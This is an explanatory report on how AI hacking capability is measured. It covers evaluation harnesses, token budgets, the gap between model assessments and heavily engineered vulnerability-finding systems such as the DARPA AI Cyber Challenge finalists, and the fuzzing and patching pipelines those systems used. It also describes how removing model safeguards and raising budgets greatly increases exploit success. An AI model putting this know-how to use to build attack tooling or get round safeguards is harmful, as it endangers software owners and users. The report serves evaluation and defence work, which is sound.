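# What heavily engineered AI hacking systems show about capability that model evaluations miss

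## Background: models, the systems around them, and what headroom means

AI developers and government institutes regularly publish assessments of how well AI models can hack, which means finding weaknesses in software, turning them into attacks and breaking into computers. In most of these assessments, the model works inside a simple program with a fixed budget. Some teams have built much larger systems around the same or similar models. These teams include the finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, companies that sell automated break-in tests, and the AI laboratories themselves, which now search widely used software for bugs. These systems' results can look much stronger than those in the assessments, which raises the question of how much ability the assessments miss.

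### What surrounds a model

A language model takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or send data over a network. If a user asks it to break into a server, the most it can return is a plan or a piece of code. Another program has to run that code, pass the output back to the model as new text, and run whatever the model writes next. This loop lets the model try something else after it gets an error message.

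A model in such a loop is an agent. The glossary of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to do a task. The network has ten public members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Researchers often call the program around the model a scaffold, whatever its size. This report uses separate names for two kinds of scaffold. An evaluation harness is the program, tools and limits within which an evaluator runs a model on test tasks. An engineered system is a large purpose-built program that combines one or more models with other tools to find, prove, exploit or fix vulnerabilities.

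Either kind has to supply tools, such as a command line or a debugger. It also has to supply memory, because a model keeps nothing between calls except what the program puts back into its input, which has a maximum length. It gives the model instructions and may check the model's answers before anyone relies on them. It also sets a budget, measured in commands, hours, dollars or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

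These parts can be simple. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at the AI company Anthropic looked for bugs in open-source software. They put the software in an isolated container and started an agent there with a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. A final agent then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

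*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) places hacking scaffolds on a range from light wrappers, which only pass commands and results back and forth, to systems with many tools, several models and human feedback. Most evaluation harnesses are near the light end, but so is Anthropic's bug-finding set-up, which means the amount of engineering in a system is a poor guide to the strength of its results.

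### One bug in a file parser

An invented example introduces most of the security vocabulary. Suppose a photo program reads files in which each picture has a caption. A number before the caption, called the length field, gives the caption's length in bytes. The program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for the caption, reads the length field, and copies that many bytes from the file into the space without checking whether they fit. If the length field is 5,000, the program writes 4,900 bytes past the end of the space, replacing whatever data was there.

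This flaw is a vulnerability. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as a weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger".

One way to find the flaw is fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and waiting for it to crash. The tester writes a fuzz target, a small function that passes a string of bytes to the code under test, here the caption reader. The fuzzer then changes the bytes repeatedly. According to Google's documentation for libFuzzer, a common fuzzer, the tool also records which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this record to generate inputs that reach further into the code. A fuzzer would probably trigger the caption bug within seconds.

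A fuzzer would have more trouble if every file ended in a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. Nearly every random change would then make the file invalid, and the program would reject it before reading the caption. A model that has read the code can write a short script that puts a large number in the length field and computes a correct checksum. Several engineered systems combine the two techniques this way. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a study of DARPA's competition, that six of the seven finalists had models write scripts to generate starting inputs for their fuzzers.

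Copying too many bytes does not always cause a crash. A caption of 101 bytes overwrites a single byte, which may not matter to the program at that moment. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program and reports an error as soon as it does something like write outside its allotted memory. Sanitizers matter even more when a model searches for bugs, because models sometimes report bugs that do not exist. Carlini and colleagues write that, for memory errors, such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". The researchers have no comparable check for logic bugs, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, because the program does nothing that a machine can easily recognise as forbidden.

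The file with 5,000 in its length field is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which Zhang and colleagues define as "an input that triggers abnormal execution". It makes the photo program crash and does nothing else for an attacker. To turn it into an exploit, the attacker would have to choose the 4,900 extra bytes so that the program keeps running and carries out the attacker's own instructions, despite defences such as an operating system that shuffles where code and data lie in memory. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a crash shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable. It doesn't show whether anyone could do harm with the bug. People making claims about AI hacking often don't distinguish between causing a crash and building an exploit.

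If the maintainers of the photo program do not know about the bug, it is a zero-day. The term comes from *zero day attack*, which NIST's glossary defines as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Zero-days are useful for testing models because a model cannot have memorised them from its training text. However, nobody knows how many zero-days remain in a program, so nobody can say what share of them a system found. Test organisers get around this by planting vulnerabilities themselves, which are called synthetic vulnerabilities.

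### Headroom and the floor

Let $P(m, h, b)$ be the share of a fixed set of tasks that model $m$ solves in system $h$ with budget $b$. Rodriguez and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old, on 50 hacking puzzles with a limit of 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11, so $P$ was 0.22 for that model, system and budget.

The same model can score differently in different harnesses. In one benchmark that Cheng and colleagues report, models try to exploit 41 known bugs in a browser component. A model from outside Anthropic gained full control of the component in two cases when run in a proprietary scaffold. In the standard harness, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview ever gained full control. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) makes a similar comparison on a live network and attributes the differences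 among several agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 to their scaffolds.

Headroom is the gap between what a model achieves in the evaluation and what it could achieve on the same tasks in the best feasible system and budget:

$$\text{headroom} = P(m, h^*, b^*) - P(m, h_{\text{eval}}, b_{\text{eval}})$$

Nobody observes the best feasible system $h^*$. A real engineered system gives only a lower bound on the first term, provided it ran on the same tasks. Which systems are feasible also depends on who is building them. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that malicious actors vary in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. A state agency may therefore have more headroom than a lone criminal with the same model.

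Evaluators try to close the gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, budget or further training to get a model to show its ability. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks only for a level of elicitation that suits the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use, for example, has no reason to build the best possible system. The Network also warns that elicitation can produce scores that are too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported results.

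Headroom alone does not show how much the model contributed. Measuring that also requires the floor, $P(\text{no model}, h^*, b^*)$, which is the share of tasks that the system's other tools solve without the model. The budget here must be measured in money or machine time, since a fuzzer uses no tokens.

A hypothetical example shows why the floor matters. Out of 100 tasks, a model solves 30 in an evaluation harness and 70 in the best system, including the original 30. The headroom is 40 points. Without the model, the system's fuzzers solve 35 of the 70 on the same budget. The model solved 10 of those 35 in the evaluation, which leaves 25 tasks in the headroom that don't need a model. So only 15 of the 40 points certainly depend on the model. The other 25 are ambiguous, because the model might well have solved some of them without the fuzzers.

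### The argument under test

The case for thinking that assessments miss a lot goes as follows.

1. Engineered systems use the same models that evaluators test.
2. These systems achieve more than the models achieve in evaluation harnesses.
3. The difference is ability that the models already had and that the harnesses did not draw out.
4. Therefore published assessments understate what the models can do.

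Work outside security makes this plausible. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompts, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. The survey drew on other people's benchmark results and predates the hacking systems of 2025 and 2026. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of scaffolds on a test for general-purpose assistants, describes it as conventional wisdom that the choice of scaffold makes a meaningful difference. The size of the difference varies. The same study cites a large experiment by Gringras (2026) in which scaffolds had little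 effect on safety benchmarks once the format of the questions stayed the same.

Many engineered systems run models from several companies at once, and no evaluator tested that mixture, so even the claim that the models are the same needs some care. The more serious doubts are about how the results are compared and what explains the gap. The argument can fail in four ways.

Subtracting one score from another is meaningful only if both come from the same set of tasks, and they rarely do. Evaluators often use puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string, whereas the final of DARPA's competition had 63 vulnerabilities, most of them synthetic, in real open-source projects. A higher score in the final could just mean that the bugs were easier to find.

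An engineered system's results may come from tools that involve no AI. Fuzzers had found thousands of bugs in mature software such as Chrome and OpenSSL before anyone combined them with a language model, and all seven finalist systems ran fuzzers in parallel. If such tools find many bugs without a model, much of what an engineered system achieves is weak evidence of its model's capability.

A larger budget may explain the gap without any help from clever engineering. Each finalist team could spend 85,000 dollars on computing and 50,000 dollars on model use. Extra budget matters in plain harnesses too: AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow hacking problems fell only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. It is possible to separate the two effects by running the evaluation harness with the large budget:

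$$\text{headroom} = \underbrace{P(m, h^*, b^*) - P(m, h_{\text{eval}}, b^*)}_{\text{better system}} + \underbrace{P(m, h_{\text{eval}}, b^*) - P(m, h_{\text{eval}}, b_{\text{eval}})}_{\text{larger budget}}$$

If nearly all of the headroom comes from the larger budget, the assessment still understates the model, but the evaluator can fix this by raising a limit and does not need to build anything. (The split is not unique. Improving the system first and the budget afterwards can give different shares.)

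The last worry is selective reporting. An evaluator normally publishes a score over every task in the set, including failures. A company or laboratory that describes its engineered system can choose which discoveries to write about, and may leave out the targets where it found nothing. The reported cost of a discovery can also be too low if it covers only the run that succeeded and not the ones that failed.

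### Ability that a system reveals and ability that it adds

It is hard to establish whether the models "already had" the missing ability. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that a language model is always tested together with some elicitation protocol, even if it is only a prompt. They give the example of a model that can add but not multiply. If a prompt explains in full how to multiply by repeated addition, with worked demonstrations, the model will produce correct products, but it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one.

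Suppose a model misses the caption bug in the photo program when told to review the code, but finds it when told to check every length field. We would naturally say that the better instruction revealed something the model could already do. If instead the system runs a fuzzer that produces the crashing file, and the model only writes the report, then the system added the ability to find the bug. A case where the model's fourth guess is right after a sanitizer shows that its first three were wrong falls between these two.

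For such mixed cases, Anwar and colleagues point to game theory, which has rules for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. One of them, the Shapley value, credits each component with the average improvement in the result when it joins the system, taken over every order in which the components could join. Anwar and colleagues say it is an open problem which rule suits systems built on language models.

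Someone who wants to know what an attacker could do doesn't need to settle much of this, because an attacker gets the output of the whole system, whichever component is responsible for it. The engineering may also be within reach, since DARPA's competition is releasing all the finalist systems as open source. Much smaller efforts can help too. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that compute budgets within easy reach of most adversaries substantially improved an agent's hacking performance, and it recommends that assessors keep raising such settings until the results stop improving.

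The floor still matters for this purpose. If fuzzers alone would find the bug in the photo program, attackers could find it before the model existed, and withholding the model would not stop them. The model adds to what an attacker can do by the difference between the whole system's results and the best the attacker could do without the model. This is true whether the model had the ability all along or gained it from a well-written prompt.

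## How published assessments run a model

A published score depends on choices the evaluator makes before the model sees the task. Most are ordinary engineering decisions, such as how much output to show the model or when to end an attempt, but any of them can lower the score without any change to the model. Together they make up the evaluation harness and its budget, $h_{\text{eval}}$ and $b_{\text{eval}}$ in the headroom formula.

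### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator turns the photo program with the caption bug into a test. The program runs on a small web server that accepts uploaded pictures. The evaluator puts the server in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, and saves a secret string (the "flag") in a file that only the server can read. The model gets a second container, with a command line and a network connection to the first. It passes if it returns the flag, which requires finding the bug and building an exploit that makes the server reveal the file. Hackers call this kind of test a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge.

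The evaluator also has to pick a version of the model. Developers train models to refuse many hacking requests and add filters that block others. An evaluator who leaves these safeguards on measures what the public can get from the model, which may be far less than the model can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, GPT-6 Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for demonstration exploits. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The testers for AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used versions without cyber safeguards. Names can also mislead, because versions of the same model may have different names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model.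 Fable has strong safeguards and anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The evaluator next sets up the target, deciding whether the model sees the photo program's source code and whether the server's usual defences are on. Withholding the code may hide a model's skill at reading it. Switching off defences can raise a score above what an attacker would achieve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, describes a test with a defence switched off. The model found a bug in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, and built an exploit that ran its own instructions there. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, a barrier around that part. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need another exploit to get past it.

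The model then receives the system prompt, its standing instructions for the whole attempt. A prompt for the photo server might name the file that holds the flag and state that the server has at least one vulnerability. The second detail helps a lot because it gives the model a reason to keep looking. With a vaguer prompt, the model might report a suspicious line of code and stop, and the evaluator would record a failure without learning whether the model could have built the exploit.

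The model then starts running commands and reading their outputs, and small details of this loop affect how well it does. If the harness shows only the first few thousand characters of each output, the model may never see the line that explains why its exploit crashed. If the harness kills every command after a minute, the model cannot run a fuzzer long enough to find much.

The choice of tools has similar effects. A debugger lets the model pause the photo program and see exactly which data in memory the oversized caption replaced. Without one, the model has to guess, and an evaluator could mistake the lack of a tool for a lack of skill. Internet access is a harder choice. Irregular told OpenAI that it ran its tests without public internet access. Blocking access stops a model from looking up a published solution or attacking somebody else's computer, but it also stops the model from downloading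 tools that any real attacker could get.

Memory becomes a problem in long attempts. Since the model keeps nothing between calls, a simple harness sends it the whole history each time. Say that each command and its output add 2,000 tokens. The model reads about 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second, and so on. After $n$ commands it has read

$$2{,}000\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1{,}000\,n(n+1)$$

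tokens. If the budget counts a token every time the model reads it, a cap of 2.5 million runs out after 49 commands. If the budget counts each token only once, the same cap allows 1,250 commands. So two evaluators can report identical token budgets and give the model very different amounts of work to do.

Many harnesses shorten the history through compaction, which replaces older commands and outputs with a summary. Compaction makes little difference with a small token budget but a large difference with a big one. With 100 million tokens, counting tokens again each time the model rereads them, the model in the example gets through 315 commands without compaction. If the harness cuts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the same budget allows roughly 1,600. Without compaction, the attempt may also end early because the history no longer fits into the model's input. However,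 a poor summary can lose a detail that the exploit needs, such as a memory address.

An attempt ends when the model returns the flag, gives up or reaches a limit. The limit may be a number of commands, such as the 30 in the test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, or a number of tokens or hours. The score doesn't include anything the model would have done after the limit. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran some expert-led tests in which the model worked for 12 hours at a time. In one test, the model found several unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and used one to give an ordinary user higher privileges, all within the 12 hours. In another, it succeeded after a further 12 hours. If the limit had been one hour, OpenAI would probably have recorded both tests as failures.

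### Repeated attempts and scoring

A model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, an evaluator who makes five attempts has a 23% chance of seeing a success, and will most likely report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one success, assuming that the attacker can tell which attempt worked and that the failures don't alert anyone. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

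Running only a few attempts also makes models hard to compare. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later training snapshot of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. Chance could easily produce a difference that large. The later snapshot also completed a simulated attack on a second network, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

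Evaluators can then score the attempts in several ways. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average is a better measure of the model's reliability, while the number of scenarios solved at least once is closer to what an attacker with time to retry could do and is more useful for estimating headroom.

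Scoring attempts only as pass or fail can also hide partial progress. AISI divides its simulated company attack into 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22 on average. Its 30% success rate alone would not have shown that the failed attempts also got far into the network.

### The settings in use

Settings vary a lot even within one institute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, while the institute allows 20 times as many for its harder CTF challenges. The table lists the main settings of several recent assessments. "Not stated" means the evaluator's own article on the test doesn't give the setting.

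| Assessment | Tasks | Limit on one attempt | Attempts, agent and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow suite | Self-contained hacking tasks that take a human expert up to 12 hours | 2.5 million tokens | Simple agent; number of attempts not stated |
| AISI, easier CTF challenges | Two levels, "technical non-expert" and "apprentice" | 2.5 million tokens | 10 attempts for older models, 5 from GPT-5 onwards; agent not stated |
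| AISI, harder CTF challenges | Two levels, "practitioner" and "expert" | 50 million tokens | 5 attempts; agent not stated |
| AISI, simulated company network | A 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours | 100 million tokens | 10 attempts for Mythos Preview; agent not stated |
| Irregular, three suites | 226 challenges on real products, 10 long scenarios, 22 short tasks | Not stated | No public internet; agent and number of attempts not stated |
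| OpenAI, expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra | Real products, including a hardened operating system | Runs of 12 hours | Experts led the tests |

The gaps make some results hard to interpret. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's expert-led test produced a working exploit against a hardened operating system with the same model. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently, or their targets may differ in other ways. The model may also have had more time in OpenAI's test, or more help from the experts who set it up. Outsiders can't tell which explains the difference because Irregular doesn't report any limits on turns, tokens or attempts.

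Irregular's largest suite, FrontierCyber, avoids one weakness of the photo-server test because it uses real products with no planted bugs. The model gets a goal that the testers can verify, such as reading data it isn't authorized to see. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite.

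Anthropic's tests have also moved towards real software. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports results on tests that include Firefox 147, named after a version of the browser, and OSS-Fuzz, which shares its name with Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects.

Developers use such tests to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats cybersecurity as one of four areas of potentially severe risk. OpenAI's highest capability level is Critical, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company's decision that both of its newest models have reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the cyber evaluations that informed this decision from others listed as "additional informational assessments".

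OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company tried several elicitation methods, including different scaffolds and prompts where relevant. It calls the results a "lower bound" and says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer attempts, new kinds of interaction and other scaffolds might raise them. Builders of engineered systems spend their time on most of these. The statement doesn't estimate how far above the bound the model's real ability might lie. A lower bound can confirm that a model has crossed a danger threshold but can't rule it out.

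### Why AISI keeps its agent simple

Evaluators have known for years that a basic agent can understate a model's capability. Cybench is a 2024 benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The Cybench paper describes its own agent as far from the frontier, and the hardest task that any model solved without help in the paper had taken human teams 11 minutes. Government testers later used a different agent and solved a task that takes human teams 75 minutes. They may also have had a newer version of the model, so the agent may not account for all of the improvement. Current models have long surpassed both results.

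AISI keeps its own agent simple because it wants to measure how fast models are improving, which requires testing old and new models in the same way. Its narrow suite consists of self-contained tasks in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

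AISI uses a model's success rates on all the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

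All these figures assume the cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI states that the cap and the simple agent artificially lower success rates and understate what models can do with more tokens and better scaffolds. It accepts this so that it can measure time horizons and compare them across models. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

The token cap is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it may understate some models more than others. AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. If so, the cap hides more of a new model's ability than an old one's. The horizons would then be too low for all models, and the growth rate would probably be too low too. The horizon is therefore a way to rank models, not an estimate of the longest attack an attacker could carry out with them this year.

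The counting problem from the photo-server example also applies. AISI's article gives the cap but not whether rereading the history counts toward it. Someone who builds another harness with a limit of 2.5 million tokens could end up with a much more generous or much stricter test.

### When a model solves everything

To estimate a time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails. The success rate normally drops as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which it falls to 80%. If the model solves even the longest tasks, the evaluator knows only that the horizon is longer than those tasks.

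AISI's suite is now saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. It contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. A full score shows that a model can do at least this much, but not how much more it can do.

If a model saturates an evaluation by solving every task in the evaluation harness, $P(m, h_{\text{eval}}, b_{\text{eval}})$ equals 1, and the headroom on those tasks is zero because no system can do better. Yet the evaluation may be missing more than ever, since it doesn't test what the model could do on harder tasks. Better elicitation can't fix this, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

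New tasks can also show that a perfect score overstated a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, but only 39% on a version that uses vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, or the model's training text may have contained descriptions of the older ones, or even finished exploits, so that part of the original score came from memory. The two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If memory did contribute, the 100% score overstates what the model can do with an unfamiliar bug, but it still doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do at its best.

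Harder tests may not stay useful for long either. AISI built a new simulated network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI planned to include networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, because it expected undefended networks to stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

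## Inside the AI Cyber Challenge systems

The best-documented engineered systems come from the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds and patches software vulnerabilities with no human help. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* links to the code of all seven systems and to the software that computed the scores.

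### The rules of the final

Seven of 42 teams got through the semifinal in August 2024. The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the teams lost access to their systems when the round opened. The systems could connect only to the competition's server, approved model providers and whatever they needed to build the software under test. Each team had a budget of 85,000 dollars for computing and 50,000 dollars for models.

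Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges, which the organisers made from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project has 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave 70, and some teams' reports still use that figure. Eight challenges had no planted bug, so a system could score on them only by finding a zero-day.

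The organisers wrote most of the planted bugs by hand. They drew on old vulnerabilities but made new ones so that no model could have memorised them. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by the lead developer of the download tool curl, describes how the organisers added flaws to the project's existing code. Some of the bugs were rather artificial. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a core member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that a few bugs in the practice rounds needed an input containing a particular string, such as "crashycrashy". Random changes to a file would almost never produce that string, but a model that reads the code can copy it. Such bugs therefore probably exaggerate the value of a model.

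There were two types of challenge. In a full scan, the CRS received a whole project and had 12 hours to find bugs anywhere in it. In a delta scan, it also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find bugs that the change introduced or exposed. An old bug in a disabled feature would count, for example, if the change switched the feature on. The final had 16 full scans and 32 delta scans, and a CRS could have up to eight challenges running at once.

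In both types, a bug counted only if an input to one of the project's fuzz targets made the program crash, but nobody had to build an exploit. Timeouts and running out of memory could also count as crashes, and for Java the sanitizer could catch some errors unrelated to memory, such as command injection.

A CRS could send in four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
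| PoV | An input that crashes the program through a fuzz target | Up to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes the bug and keeps the program working | Up to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a bug report sent by the organisers is correct | Up to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement that a PoV, a patch or a report concern the same bug | Up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 if any link is wrong |

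Points fell steadily over the time allowed. With $t$ hours left out of $T$, a PoV, patch or assessment earned the fraction

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2T}$$

of its full value. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by a factor that depended on $r$, the share of the system's submissions that were right:

$$\text{challenge score} = \left(1 - (1 - r)^4\right) \times (\text{PoV} + \text{patch} + \text{assessment} + \text{bundle})$$

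Suppose a CRS works on a six-hour delta scan, submits a PoV after an hour and a half, and submits a patch after three hours. The PoV earns 1.75 points and the patch 4.5. A bundle linking a PoV to a patch is worth half their combined points, here about 3.1, which brings the total to 9.4. Adding one wrong patch would reduce $r$ to 3/4 and the score by only 0.4%, so a system could risk a few guesses. Adding six wrong patches would reduce $r$ to 1/3 and the score by about 20%.

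Finding and proving the bug earned less than a fifth of the points in this example. A team's total score mostly measures how well its system patched bugs and matched patches to them, so the number of vulnerabilities the system found is a better guide to hacking ability.

### What the teams put in

Each finalist received 2 million dollars to improve its system over the following year (The Record, *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, 2025). DARPA added 100,000 dollars of computing for development, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team 50,000 dollars of model credits. That makes 2.25 million dollars per team before prizes, or nearly 16 million for all seven. The three practice rounds had separate budgets totaling another 140,000 dollars per team.

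Team sizes varied a lot. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report on the winning system, has 46 authors from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. About 15 people worked full time on 42-b3yond-6ug's system, BugBuster, and the team also hired a few professional programmers. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the report on the fourth-place system, has eight authors. Author lists are a rough guide to the work involved, but Zhang and colleagues also describe this team as one of the smallest. AI wrote more than 90% of the team's code.

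The team behind the Artiphishell system also used more than 10 billion OpenAI tokens during development, according to UCSB's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. That is enough for 4,000 attempts if each used AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens.

Much of the labour went into keeping the systems running. lkmidas's team collected more than 200 real bugs from over 80 projects for testing, but only about 80 of the bugs were usable. For a long time, BugBuster broke so often that the team could hardly measure how well it found bugs. Its main fuzzers stopped halfway through the first practice round because their collection of inputs had grown too large to pack and unpack. The security company Trail of Bits had similar trouble with Buttercup, which finished second in the contest. Its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes Buttercup as the best system in the first practice round but says it "crashed hard" in the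 second. Team Atlanta, the group behind Atlantis, writes that the contest demanded "extreme engineering reliability" alongside new ideas.

### From source code to patch

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a delta scan examines a change to the photo program that deletes a check keeping captions under 100 bytes. Every file must also end in a correct checksum. All the systems followed the same broad route, though none used every technique below.

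Conventional software does the first job, building the program. The CRS compiles each fuzz target once for each sanitizer. For example, Sheng and colleagues mention that the Dropbear project's 17 fuzz targets, with three sanitizers each, became more than 50 programs to fuzz.

The fuzzers then need seeds, which are sample inputs that they modify to create new ones. Five teams had collected seeds beforehand from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. BugBuster sorted its collection by file type. For an unfamiliar project, a small model agent read the fuzz targets and selected which file types to fetch. For the photo program, it would select images.

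Next, ordinary fuzzers start on all the fuzz targets in parallel, in some systems on a large scale. Kim and colleagues planned for about 3,000 processor cores on each delta scan and 1,500 on each full scan. Fuzzing at this scale creates more inputs than the system can store or reuse. A component of BugBuster kept only inputs that reached new code, while FuzzingBrain, the system Sheng and colleagues built, deleted any file more than 10 minutes old.

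The photo program's checksum soon stops the fuzzers, so they need a model-written script that produces valid files. Most systems had a model write such scripts at the start of a challenge. Four also did this later, when records of which code had been reached showed that the fuzzers were not getting past a certain point.

Five systems looked for suspicious code directly. All five used models, and some also used static analysers, which are conventional programs that inspect code without running it. RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, began with a static analyser that produced thousands of candidate bugs. A model then answered in one word whether each candidate looked real, and the system ranked the candidates by the probability the model assigned to "yes". This takes little compute because the model writes only one token per candidate. A slower agent then studied the best candidates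 in detail. lkmidas, who heard the team explain this on a podcast, gives a false-alarm rate of 99.99% for the static analysers and roughly 50% after the slower agent. In the photo program, the candidate is easy to spot because the change deletes a length check.

A system earns nothing for a candidate bug unless it produces a file that crashes the program. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split the work of making this file between two model agents. The first looks for an input that reaches the suspect code, here a valid picture with a caption. The second alters the input until the bug occurs, here by raising the length field. Both agents use conventional tools, such as a debugger and records of which lines ran. If a model's file narrowly fails to crash the program, say because the caption is exactly 100 bytes long, the system can pass it to the fuzzers, which may need to change only a byte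 or two. Five systems passed model-made files to fuzzers this way, and three also gave models information from the fuzzers.

Once a file seems to work, a conventional validator runs it again with a sanitizer on. Atlantis also ran it on the program as it was before the change, since a crash there would mean the bug was old and worth no points.

The fuzzers may have found thousands of other files that trigger the same bug, so the system has to remove duplicates. Most systems did this with conventional methods, such as comparing which functions were running at the moment of the crash. FuzzingBrain also showed pairs of crash reports to three different models and treated two crashes as the same bug if at least two models agreed. BugBuster's team also tried using a model but gave up because it merged bugs that had different causes. All seven systems submitted a PoV as soon as they had a new one,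 because a correct duplicate did not hurt their accuracy.

Models do most of the patching. The sanitizer reports the line that wrote past the end of the memory set aside for the caption, but the fix may belong in the function that reads the length field. Four systems therefore used one agent to find the cause and then another to write the patch. In all seven, a model searched the code for whatever else it needed and then wrote the change.

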